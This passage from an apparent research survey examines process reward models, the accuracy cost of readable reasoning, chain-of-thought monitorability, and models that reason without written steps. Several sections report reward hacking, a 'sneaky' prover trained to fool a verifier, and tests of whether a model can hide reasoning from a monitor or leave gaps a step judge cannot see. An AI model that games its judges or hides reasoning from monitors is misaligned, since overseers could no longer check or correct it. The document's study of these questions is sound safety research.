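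Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a policy moves further from the reward model's training data as it learns. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and its scores can change substantially when a solution is merely reworded. This could lower the score of any new method, but extrapolation can also make scores too high.

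A PRM trained on narrow data can still accept solutions that are new to it. The PRM800K labels cover only MATH problems and solutions from a single model, yet the PRM trained on them accepted 87.3% of correct OlympiadBench solutions and 86.3% of correct Omni-MATH solutions, all written by other models.

### Steps that a weaker model can't use

Completion labels have a more specific bias against unfamiliar steps. A valid step gets a low rating if the completer, the model that tries to finish the solution, can't use it to reach the correct answer.

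Suppose Ann gets 6 votes in an election and Bob gets 4. In how many orders could the votes be counted so that Ann is ahead after every vote? The answer is 42. An ordinary solution starts from the fact that Ann must get the first two votes, then works through many cases.

A cleverer solution begins with an odd step. It takes each order that starts with a vote for Ann but later reaches a tie, and swaps the names on every vote up to the first tie. The totals stay the same, but the order now starts with a vote for Bob. Repeating the swap restores the original order, so each of the original orders matches exactly one that starts with Bob. Since 84 orders start with Bob, 84 also start with Ann and reach a tie. Ann does not stay ahead throughout in any of these 168 orders. There are 210 possible orders, so the answer is 210 − 168 = 42.

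Now suppose a completer tries to finish the solution eight times from each opening step. The results below are made up.

| Opening step | Completer | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann must get the first two votes | Weaker | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Swap the votes up to the first tie | Weaker | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the votes up to the first tie | Stronger | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |

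The weaker model fails to use the fact that the swap matches two groups of equal size, so it goes back to counting cases and doesn't reach the correct answer. The swap receives the lowest possible label, although it makes the rest of the problem easy for anyone who understands it. A PRM trained on many such labels would learn to give this kind of step a low score.

Hard labels set a fairly low bar, because a step counts as good if even one of its eight completions is correct. If the completer could use the swap in 30% of its attempts, all eight would fail only about 6% of the time. At 10%, they would all fail 43% of the time. The bias is strongest against steps that the completer can almost never use. Zhang and colleagues found that requiring more correct completions before a step counted as good made their PRMs worse.

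*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of error by using four models as completers on the *ProcessBench* solutions and comparing the resulting labels with the experts' labels. When a completer's labels put the first error earlier than the experts' labels did, they marked a valid step as wrong. These mistakes were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved by itself, which are the problems where a new method would be most useful.

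To correct for a weak completer, Ding and colleagues divide the soft label by the completer's success rate from scratch and cap the result at 1. If the weaker model solves the election problem in 25% of its attempts, the ordinary opening rises from 0.375 to 1. The swap stays at 0 because every completion from it failed, and dividing 0 by the success rate still gives 0. They also leave out problems that the completer seldom solves, which removes many bad labels but leaves the PRM with no training on those problems.

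Yang and colleagues labeled the steps of 1,000 solutions with two different completers to measure how much the choice of completer matters. The hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions. Some of this disagreement comes from flawed steps that were labeled correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that a completer can repair a flawed step and still reach the right answer.

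Completion labels favor steps that the completer can use, through the mechanism that the limit claim describes. The measurements show this effect on difficult problems, but they don't show how often the rejected steps were novel. A step can be hard for a small model to continue from just because the remaining algebra is long.

### Failed attempts to train on step rewards

Two reports of failure might seem to support the claim that process supervision limits novel reasoning. One is from DeepSeek, which tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. PRMs are also vulnerable to reward hacking. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but decided that their benefits in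 large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation.

These reasons don't include the PRM rejecting novel methods. The difficulty in judging steps could include rejecting valid ones, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened or whether it happened more often for unfamiliar steps. The other two problems would occur even if judges accepted new methods.

Unclear step boundaries affect both familiar and unfamiliar methods. Some models in *ProcessBench* broke their solutions into short fragments that made little sense alone, while others put several deductions into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to divide the solutions more consistently before labeling. A judge that gives one score to a paragraph with four deductions can't show which of them was wrong, even if all four are conventional.

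Reward hacking happens when a judge scores responses higher than they deserve. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes policies that learned to write empty or nonsensical responses, which a process reward model scored highly. Other policies put an entire solution into one long step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behavior when their method of comparing attempts accidentally penalized solutions with more steps. A model that stops reasoning because empty answers score well has lost ability, but not because the judge rejected a better method.

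One kind of reward hacking looks more like what the limit claim predicts. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* reports that a model trained on step rewards became cautious and brief. It analyzed the given conditions thoroughly, which earned good scores, and then made wrong decisions based on that analysis. The paper attributes this behavior to the model learning which patterns earn rewards and avoiding the PRM's scrutiny. A model could also become cautious because the PRM penalizes bold steps. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the PRM gave low scores to valid bold steps.

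Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report the other failure in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small models on puzzles involving either chains of logical rules or linear equations disguised as restaurant prices. About half the puzzles lacked the information needed for an answer, and the models were supposed to recognize this.

Liu and colleagues tried many kinds of step reward. They divided the reasoning by sentence, by line or by explicit markers, and scored the steps using a language model, a rule that checked intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. They gave step rewards separately from the outcome reward or combined the two with weights. None of these rewards gave a useful training signal for any of the three models on either kind of puzzle. They said that suitable rewards were very hard to design and that even plausible ones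 worked only for a particular task.

These puzzles left little room for a new method. In the price puzzles, a single chain of equations led to the answer, and a rule could check each price along the way. The failure is therefore unlikely to have come from rejecting novel reasoning. Training on outcomes alone often failed too. On the price puzzles, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right for half the puzzles. The models were failing because they had too few successful attempts to learn from. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts helped, and Qwen3-1.7B improved the most, from 50.0% to 99.3% accuracy.

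## What it costs to reward readable reasoning

A judge that never rejected a valid step could still make a model weaker if it gave higher scores to steps that are easy to read. A model's most reliable way of solving a problem may be hard for a person to follow, and a model trained to avoid it will lose some accuracy. Several teams have measured this loss, but they defined readability differently. Some wanted the reasoning to stay in one language, and others wanted solutions in which a reader would notice any errors.

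A solution can meet one of these requirements and fail another. "x + 2 = 7, donc x = 5" solves the equation 3(x + 2) = 21 and is easy to check, but it breaks a one-language rule. The earlier solution by trial, which starts from x = 4, is easy to check and uses one language, but a step judge might mark it down. How much one requirement reduces performance is therefore only a rough guide to how much another would, and these experiments did not directly test the requirement that a judge approve each step.

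### DeepSeek's language reward

The reward that DeepSeek used to discourage language mixing in R1 is a simple proportion, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards, so the total has the form success + λ × approval, with λ = 1 and a word count in place of a judge. If a correct answer earns 1, writing 10% of the words in the wrong language lowers the reward by 0.1, so mixing languages this much raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The word count never penalizes a strange method written in the right language, but it also gives full marks to a wrong solution written entirely in that language.

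DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, its math scores were about the same, and its coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

This loss is small, but the 7B model had started from the same example solutions as R1, which DeepSeek had chosen partly for their readable, conversational style. The test therefore measures the loss from keeping a model readable. Making an unreadable model readable could cause a larger loss.

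### Other languages, other costs

Later experiments give more exact figures. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes small models trained on math problems in languages such as Ukrainian and Korean, with and without a language reward. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models with a reward for reasoning either in English or in the language of the question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, added a language reward to a model they had already taught to reason in Greek. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, instead blocked an already trained model from writing English words while it answered questions in Chinese.

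| Source | Model and task | Constraint | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Llama-3.2-3B, grade-school math in Ukrainian | Reward for Ukrainian words | 70.9% without, 62.5% with |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, general knowledge in Korean | Reward for Korean words | 31.5% without, 31.0% with |
| Dobler and colleagues | Models of up to 8B, math and puzzles in 11 languages | Reward for the question's language instead of English | 1.3 to 4.1 points lower on average, depending on the model |
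| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 in Chinese | English words blocked | 5.6 points lower |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Greek reasoning problems | Reward for matching the question's language | 77.2% without, 77.2% with |

The largest loss in the table is for Ukrainian. The model solved about 54% of the problems before reinforcement learning. When only correct answers earned rewards, it switched almost entirely to English and reached 70.9%. With the language reward, it kept about 82% of its words in Ukrainian, but accuracy improved only half as much. The reward had a weight of 0.5, so reasoning entirely in English would have had to raise the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points to earn as much as reasoning entirely in Ukrainian. The researchers also tried removing the language reward and resampling whenever an attempt was mostly in English. Accuracy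 was 63.8%, so the loss seems to come from using Ukrainian rather than from how it was enforced.

The model probably didn't lose a mathematical method. Grade-school problems need the same few methods in any language, and this model was better at carrying them out in English. A test on a 7B model supports this. After training on Chinese problems, that model also switched to reasoning in English, and of the problems it could solve when asked in Chinese, it could also solve 95.7% when asked in English. The training mostly let it apply its English skills to Chinese questions.

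If weak language skills cause the loss, it should be larger in languages the model handles less well. Dobler and colleagues found this pattern. English had a much larger advantage over Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than over French, Chinese, Japanese or German. But every model in their comparison received some language reward, so the figures measure the effect of choosing one language over another, but not the accuracy lost by having a language reward at all. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) also reports that a language reward lowered math accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. Starting each response with a phrase in the question's language lowered accuracy less, and only slightly, while producing consistent reasoning in almost every language tested.

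Constraining the language of reasoning can even improve accuracy. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave logic puzzles to three models distilled from R1 and controlled which script they could reason in. Allowing only the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi questions by a relative 44% to 115%. Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions, while reasoning in the question's own script gave the lowest accuracy. A supervisor who reads English could therefore avoid most of the loss of accuracy in these experiments, but one who reads only Ukrainian would have to accept it or rely on a translation.

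### When mixing languages helps

Weak language skills are a less likely explanation for Li and colleagues' result, because QwQ-32B-Preview was good at both English and Chinese. It switched languages in 77.4% of its solutions to Chinese questions, though only about 4% of the text was in English. Sometimes it used an English word because the Chinese alternatives were ambiguous. For example, it used "undefined" for division by zero, because one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can mean "not yet defined". The English word also took fewer tokens.

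Blocking English lowered the model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by 5.6 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that it had mostly seen such questions in Chinese and was switching to English out of habit. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help. Using it to guide the model's writing raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The model's own switching therefore helped on some problems but left considerable room for improvement.

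Blocking words in a finished model may overstate how much a language reward hurts performance. A model that suddenly can't write a word it relies on hasn't learned an alternative, whereas training gives it time to find another way to express the same thought. Unlike a ban, a mild readability reward can also leave room for useful exceptions. Under DeepSeek's formula, a solution with 4% of its words in English would lose 0.04. If those words raised the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 points, they would add 0.056 to the expected reward, so the model would still have a slight incentive to use them. This calculation is rough because it combines one model's behavior with another's reward.

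### Language rewards that cost nothing

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found no loss in accuracy, but their test could easily have missed one. They first trained the model to imitate solutions written in Greek, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, proper formatting and finishing within the length limit. Adding a language reward left accuracy at 77.2%. About 98% of the solutions to Greek questions were in Greek with or without that reward, so it had little to correct. They also ran each version only once. In an earlier experiment, changing only the random seed had moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points, so they could have missed a loss of several points.

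Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a more ambitious success in *Think Natively*. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on math problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. If a detector found a second language in the reasoning or the answer, the response scored −1, even if it was correct. The models reached nearly 100% language consistency and became more accurate.

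A second reward makes this result hard to interpret. For each problem, the team took a correct solution the model had written in English. Another language model then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the new solution's intermediate results overlapped with those in the English one. A correct answer received a reward of 1 plus this overlap. The extra help from English may have made up for any accuracy lost to the language rule.

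The overlap reward also discourages unfamiliar methods. Suppose the model solves a problem in Japanese by a clever route that shares none of the English solution's intermediate results. It earns 1, while a solution that follows the English route earns 2. Both are correct, so losing the clever route would lower measured accuracy only if that route also solved problems that the usual one couldn't. The experiment shows that small models can become more accurate while keeping to one language, but its training favored methods they already knew.

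### Making solutions easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. They hoped these solutions would also be more legible to people, meaning that people could more easily follow the reasoning and spot its errors.

Their method is a game between a large model, called the prover, and a small one, called the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computation in its initial training as the prover. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the task was grade-school math with known answers. Each round had two stages:

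1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned to write solutions that scored well with the verifier. Its prompt told it to be either "helpful", which meant convincing and correct, or "sneaky", which meant convincing and wrong.

The next round began by training a new verifier on examples that included the earlier provers' solutions, so it could learn to recognize tricks that had worked on previous verifiers. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that the verifier would accept, and its mistakes became subtler.

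The most effective reward compared each solution's verifier score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The examples below use made-up scores to show how it works.

| Solution | Verifier's score compared with the average | Reward when helpful | Reward when sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 0.5 above | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, convincing | 0.5 above | −0.5 | 0.5 |
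| Correct, unconvincing | 0.5 below | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0.5 below | −1 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution gets −1, the same as a wrong and unconvincing one and less than the convincing wrong solution in the second row. This builds false rejection into the reward, since a small verifier might give a valid solution a low score just because its method is unusual. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward to put convincingness first. They also tried a version that put correctness first, but the sneaky prover did not become consistently harder to train, and they suspected that the verifier was learning to recognize the two provers' styles instead of their errors.

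### The legibility tax

The team tested whether the solutions were readable by asking human contractors to judge each one in at most 45 seconds. The first solutions came from a model trained only to get correct answers. As its training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate. The model had started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

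The game prevented this. By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate than that model. Contractors also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but this finding came from a pilot study whose design the team considered flawed.

The readable model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only on answers, roughly 60% compared with roughly 80%, though the paper shows these levels only in charts. This loss of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax, and it is more than twice the largest loss in the language table.

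Some of the lost accuracy may have little to do with readability. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts, so half of its training taught it to get answers wrong. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues thought this sharing might be the reason. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests that accuracy may also have suffered because the prover had no chance to reason before it began its solution, so it had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. That paper instead leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions for the verifier.

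The 20-point figure is best treated as a historical result because it comes from a GPT-4-era model on grade-school problems. Today's reasoning models normally work through a problem before they write an answer for the user. A developer can now ask for a clear answer without requiring the reasoning to be equally clear, but a supervisor then has less assurance about the reasoning.

The tax also depends on the verifier's size relative to the prover. When the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured by computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers were accurate, but their solutions were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause in either case. Still, the second result suggests a problem with using a stronger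 verifier to reduce false rejections, because a verifier that can follow almost anything gives the model little reason to write in a way that people can follow.

### Lost accuracy and lost methods

None of these experiments checked whether a new method had disappeared, and accuracy alone can't show this. Accuracy may fall because a model uses the same method but makes more mistakes in Ukrainian, or in a format that a small verifier scores highly. Accuracy can also look steady after a method is lost. Suppose a model finds a new method that is the only way to solve one problem in 100, perhaps the most valuable problem in the set. If training removes that method, accuracy falls by one point, which is too small to notice when a different random seed can change the score by several points.

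A loss of unusual methods is especially hard to detect in grade-school math, because standard methods solve every problem. A better test would use problems that a model trained only on answers sometimes solves in an unusual way. Researchers could train one copy of a model with a readability reward and another without it, sample many solutions from each, and compare the methods as well as the scores. They could then show the unusual method to the model trained for readability and ask the model to explain and use it. If the model could use it, training would have made the method rare without destroying the ability to use it.

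### Paying with computation

Developers can also get more informative reasoning without rewarding it. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this takes extra computation. Monitorability means how well a monitor, such as another model, can use what it observes to predict something about a model's behavior, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task or used a hint. This differs from checking a solution, since a monitor may detect that a model relied on a hint without being able to determine whether its proof is valid.

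OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest of which used about 100 times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. It then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning on math, science and coding tasks. The researchers varied how long each model reasoned and compared models with the same average score on three difficult tests. They found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the score of a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor.

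This makes sense because a larger model can do more calculation inside its network for each word it writes, while a smaller model has to put more of the work into its chain of thought, where a monitor can see it. In OpenAI's tests, models were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

A smaller model can use more computation than a larger one if it writes enough extra text. The computation needed to write a response is roughly proportional to the model's size times the length of the text. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens (pieces of text), and one with 10 billion needs 20,000. The smaller model uses a tenth of the computation per token but writes 20 times as many tokens, so it uses twice as much computation overall. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the version of this work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also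 describes easier monitoring at a fixed level of ability as requiring more computation.

If the developer has the extra computation anyway, choosing the smaller model also sacrifices some performance, because the larger model could use that computation to reason for longer and would then score slightly higher. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax" and thinks developers may need to accept it when they use more capable models for more important work. The measurements are preliminary, since OpenAI trained each model only once and one model didn't fit the trend. They also don't include the time a user spends waiting for a longer response.

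Because this approach doesn't penalize strange reasoning, it can't remove a valid method by wrongly rejecting it. The smaller model may still be unable to find some methods that the larger one can, and two models with the same average score may solve different problems. Swapping in the smaller model also works only if it can catch up by reasoning for longer. No smaller model can do that on problems that only the largest model at its highest effort can solve, and a new method is most likely to matter on those problems.

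## Whether reasoning becomes unreadable when left alone, and whether that helps

Researchers use language rewards and verifier games to keep a model's reasoning readable, then measure what the model loses. The opposite test is to leave the reasoning alone and reward only correct answers. If human language holds reasoning back, the model should drift away from it, and the drift should make the model better at solving problems. These are separate predictions, because a model could drift without getting any better.

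### How reasoning drifts

R1-Zero and the solver that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for answers did drift into reasoning that was hard to read. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, drifted differently, using ordinary English words strangely. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reports that o3's reasoning on hard science questions typically starts out odd but readable and soon turns into strings like "vantage parted illusions". *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a safety organization that works closely with OpenAI, saw words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" become much more frequent during training. Schoen, who has read a great deal of this kind of text, estimated that the words had roughly their usual English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. "Craft" seemed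 to mark the point where the model turned from working on a problem to preparing its answer. But a phrase like "disclaimer illusions" could appear in the middle of a math solution with no connection to the lines around it.

Schoen thinks chains of thought drift away from standard English because nothing in training requires them to stay in it. Odd words can spread without helping, because an outcome reward applies to the whole attempt. Suppose a model writes "illusions marinade, 3x + 6 = 21, 3x = 15, x = 5". Rewarding the correct answer makes every word more likely, including "illusions marinade", which contributes nothing. Useless words should appear about as often in failed attempts, so most of this effect cancels out, but chance can still make some of them more common. Drift is therefore not evidence that the new language is better for reasoning.

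It is also hard to find models whose developers left the reasoning alone. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* calls it plausible that the makers of the Qwen models trained the chain of thought directly after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, though it found no clear loss of monitorability. So a model's reasoning may be readable because its developer trained it to be.

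### Fourteen models and a faulty server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested both predictions on 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Larger models tended to produce less readable reasoning than smaller ones trained the same way, and reasoning was less readable on harder questions.

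To test whether the unreadable text was useful, Jose cut chains of thought off where they became too illegible and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the unreadable text helped compared with stopping early, but it doesn't show whether the model would have done better by continuing in readable language. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with its full reasoning and 28% when cut off, which is a fall of 53%. If the same model would have answered 65% correctly by continuing in plain English, the drift would still have made it worse.

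nostalgebraist found a more basic problem when repeating the R1 experiment. R1's weights are public, so many companies run the model on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make it produce nearly random words. Jose had run R1 through a company called Targon, while nostalgebraist used Jose's code with another company, Novita. In both cases R1 attempted 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual answer choices, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility.

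| R1 results | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The rise of about four points in correct answers is small for a test with 100 questions, but the fall in incorrect ones is harder to attribute to chance. The difference was greatest on questions whose original chains averaged 7 or higher for illegibility, where R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon's servers and 48% on Novita's. These questions were hard, since R1 got more of them wrong than usual even on Novita's servers, but difficulty can't explain a 30-point gap on the same questions. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies had compressed the model to the same numerical precision, so compression is an unlikely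 cause.

Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that faulty serving had contaminated the results, leaving the paper without good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had also heard that the grader rated some readable but hard-to-follow reasoning as more illegible than it was, though this seemed a smaller problem.

### What survives the correction

The rerun shows that R1's gibberish didn't help it, but the gibberish apparently came from a server and not from training. So the rerun doesn't show whether drift that a model learns in training would help. R1 was readable on a working server, but DeepSeek had trained it to be readable, so this isn't evidence that models stay readable when left alone. R1-Zero would be a better test, but the rerun didn't include it.

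Jose still finds some of the other results interesting, including the signs that models make some use of illegible reasoning. The results for Qwen models may depend less on which server is used, though Jose isn't confident of that. Jose also points out that illegible reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning but less than readable reasoning would. That would still worry anyone monitoring the model, because the model would be getting more out of the text than the monitor can. The argument that process supervision limits novel and superhuman reasoning needs a stronger claim, that some unreadable reasoning works better than anything the model could have written readably.

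One of Jose's analyses comes closer to testing this. Jose generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and checked whether the more readable attempts were more often correct. On many individual questions, readability correlated with correctness, either positively or negatively, but overall there was very little correlation. If leaving human language gave models a large advantage, the less readable attempts should have been correct more often. The same serving problems may have affected this test, so the result is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest a gain.

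Two experiments with small models also failed to find one. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) trained models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only accuracy and format. It added hints to questions and had a monitor judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score is the monitor's success rate when the hint mattered multiplied by its success rate when it didn't, so 80% and 75% would give 0.60. Training on math raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04 over the next 500. Training on a mixture of math, code, science and instruction-following raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09.

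Reasoning that nobody supervised therefore became easier to monitor at first, and its monitorability did not consistently decline afterward. Models that improved most at their tasks were not consistently easier or harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues attribute the early gains mainly to the models settling into a narrower set of reasoning patterns, which is little evidence of new methods. But letting the models write longer reasoning during training could improve their performance while limiting the gains in monitorability, so results from short reasoning may not apply to long reasoning.

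The other experiment rewarded drift directly. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that a small model trained to reason unreadably never found unreadable reasoning that helped. A larger model might find such reasoning, since this one had only 1.5 billion parameters and the training was small in scale. One commenter predicted that a model would need to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to develop it.

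### Reasoning without written steps

A model can also leave human language by not writing its reasoning down. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, or piece of text. With 100 layers, it can carry out at most about 100 operations in sequence before it has to write something. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so writing 1,000 tokens allows a sequence of up to 100,000 operations. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, expected models to put their reasoning into text on sufficiently hard tasks, but warned that this might not last.

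Since then, models have become much better at solving problems without writing out the steps. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's time horizon on competition math without written reasoning as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

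In December 2026, AISI put Astra's limit at problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and that of earlier models at no more than about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the 40-minute figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the lowest estimate for Astra is more than double Sol's time horizon.

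In one example from the system card, OpenAI asked three models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them not to think about the question in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Sol wrote down a candidate answer anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. Its written reasoning would have given a step judge no information about where the answer came from. The question mostly calls for recall, though, so the example isn't evidence of deep hidden reasoning.

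Astra's written reasoning, by contrast, has changed less. AISI found that it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and had more unclear phrases, but was generally understandable. There was preliminary evidence that it might become less readable in later turns of a long task. In 93% of samples, Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning could contain, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with that much control could probably meet a readability rule without losing much accuracy, at least on short problems. AISI found that this control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

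Unwritten reasoning has replaced the chain of thought on problems that used to need a short one, but longer problems still require written work. OpenAI gave Astra math problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly while doing a programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions detected the math every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text about something else.

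### Where the unwritten ability comes from

The evidence mostly links models' ability to reason without written steps to training before reinforcement learning. This differs from the drift that critics of process supervision predict, in which rewards for correct answers teach models to stop writing their steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better reasoning without written steps correlates strongly with lower perplexity in the base model, the version before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds the same correlation in evidence collected from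 several sources.

Models with lower perplexity also differ in other ways, such as size, so the correlation doesn't identify a single cause. But it suggests that a model trained with step rewards would have much of the same ability, because it would start from the same base model. Reinforcement learning seems to affect something else, a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. In 2025, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, but by late 2026 it expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improved. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's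 December findings. They said that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than they had expected.

The design of the network also affects how much sequential computation a model can do without written steps. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through some of its layers more than once before writing anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that Astra's total depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the change is modest so far. A model with far more loops could do long reasoning without text. Researchers could compare it with a similar model that had to write its steps, giving both the same amount of computation. That would be a much better test of whether human language limits reasoning than any of the evidence from strange words.

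### What this means for step judges

Unwritten reasoning matters more than strange text for the claim that process supervision limits novel and superhuman reasoning, because a step judge can't mark down a step that isn't written. A judge can mark down an odd phrase, but if the phrase didn't help the model reason, the model loses nothing by dropping it. If the phrase did help, the model can often express the same idea in ordinary words, and the experiments with language rewards suggest that this usually reduces performance only modestly.

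Hidden steps could therefore let a model escape the limit. In the earlier example with λ = 1, method A earned 1.55 and method B earned 1.30, because B's strange steps scored 0.40. Suppose the model carried out those steps without writing them down, and instead wrote steps that scored 0.95. B would then earn 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85, and training would favor it. The model would keep its better method, but the judge would have approved reasoning that didn't produce the answer. This is one of the outcomes in Gwern's trilemma.

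A strict judge could demand a justification for every result, which would stop the model from leaving a gap. The model would have to explain B or construct a conventional argument for an answer it had found by other means. A valid argument found afterward is still a proof in math, but the auditor would learn much less from a plausible justification in Byrnes's airplane project, where a proposal's value depends on what the AI understands about the design.

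For now, a model can escape this way mainly on problems it can solve without writing much. A new method for a hard research problem would probably take thousands of written tokens to develop, and a judge can still see those steps and wrongly reject them.

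## Whether checking a step requires the skill to produce it

A model may be much better at solving problems than the judge that checks its work, even when the judge can see every step. If judging a step took as much skill as producing it, judges could reliably approve only work they could have done themselves, and process supervision would hold the model near their level. If judging takes less skill, the model can surpass them. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the trained model ended up solving more problems than the weaker model that scored its answers. Whether a model can also surpass its judge when single steps are scored, and when the difference in ability is much larger, depends on what the judge has to decide.

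### Finding a route and checking one

Five towns, A to E, are joined by the roads A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A and A–C, and a traveler wants a round trip that visits every town once. The trip A–B–C–D–E–A works, and most people would find it in seconds. With 30 towns there can be more than 10³⁰ possible orders, but checking a proposed trip still only means confirming that it includes every town once and that its 30 roads exist.

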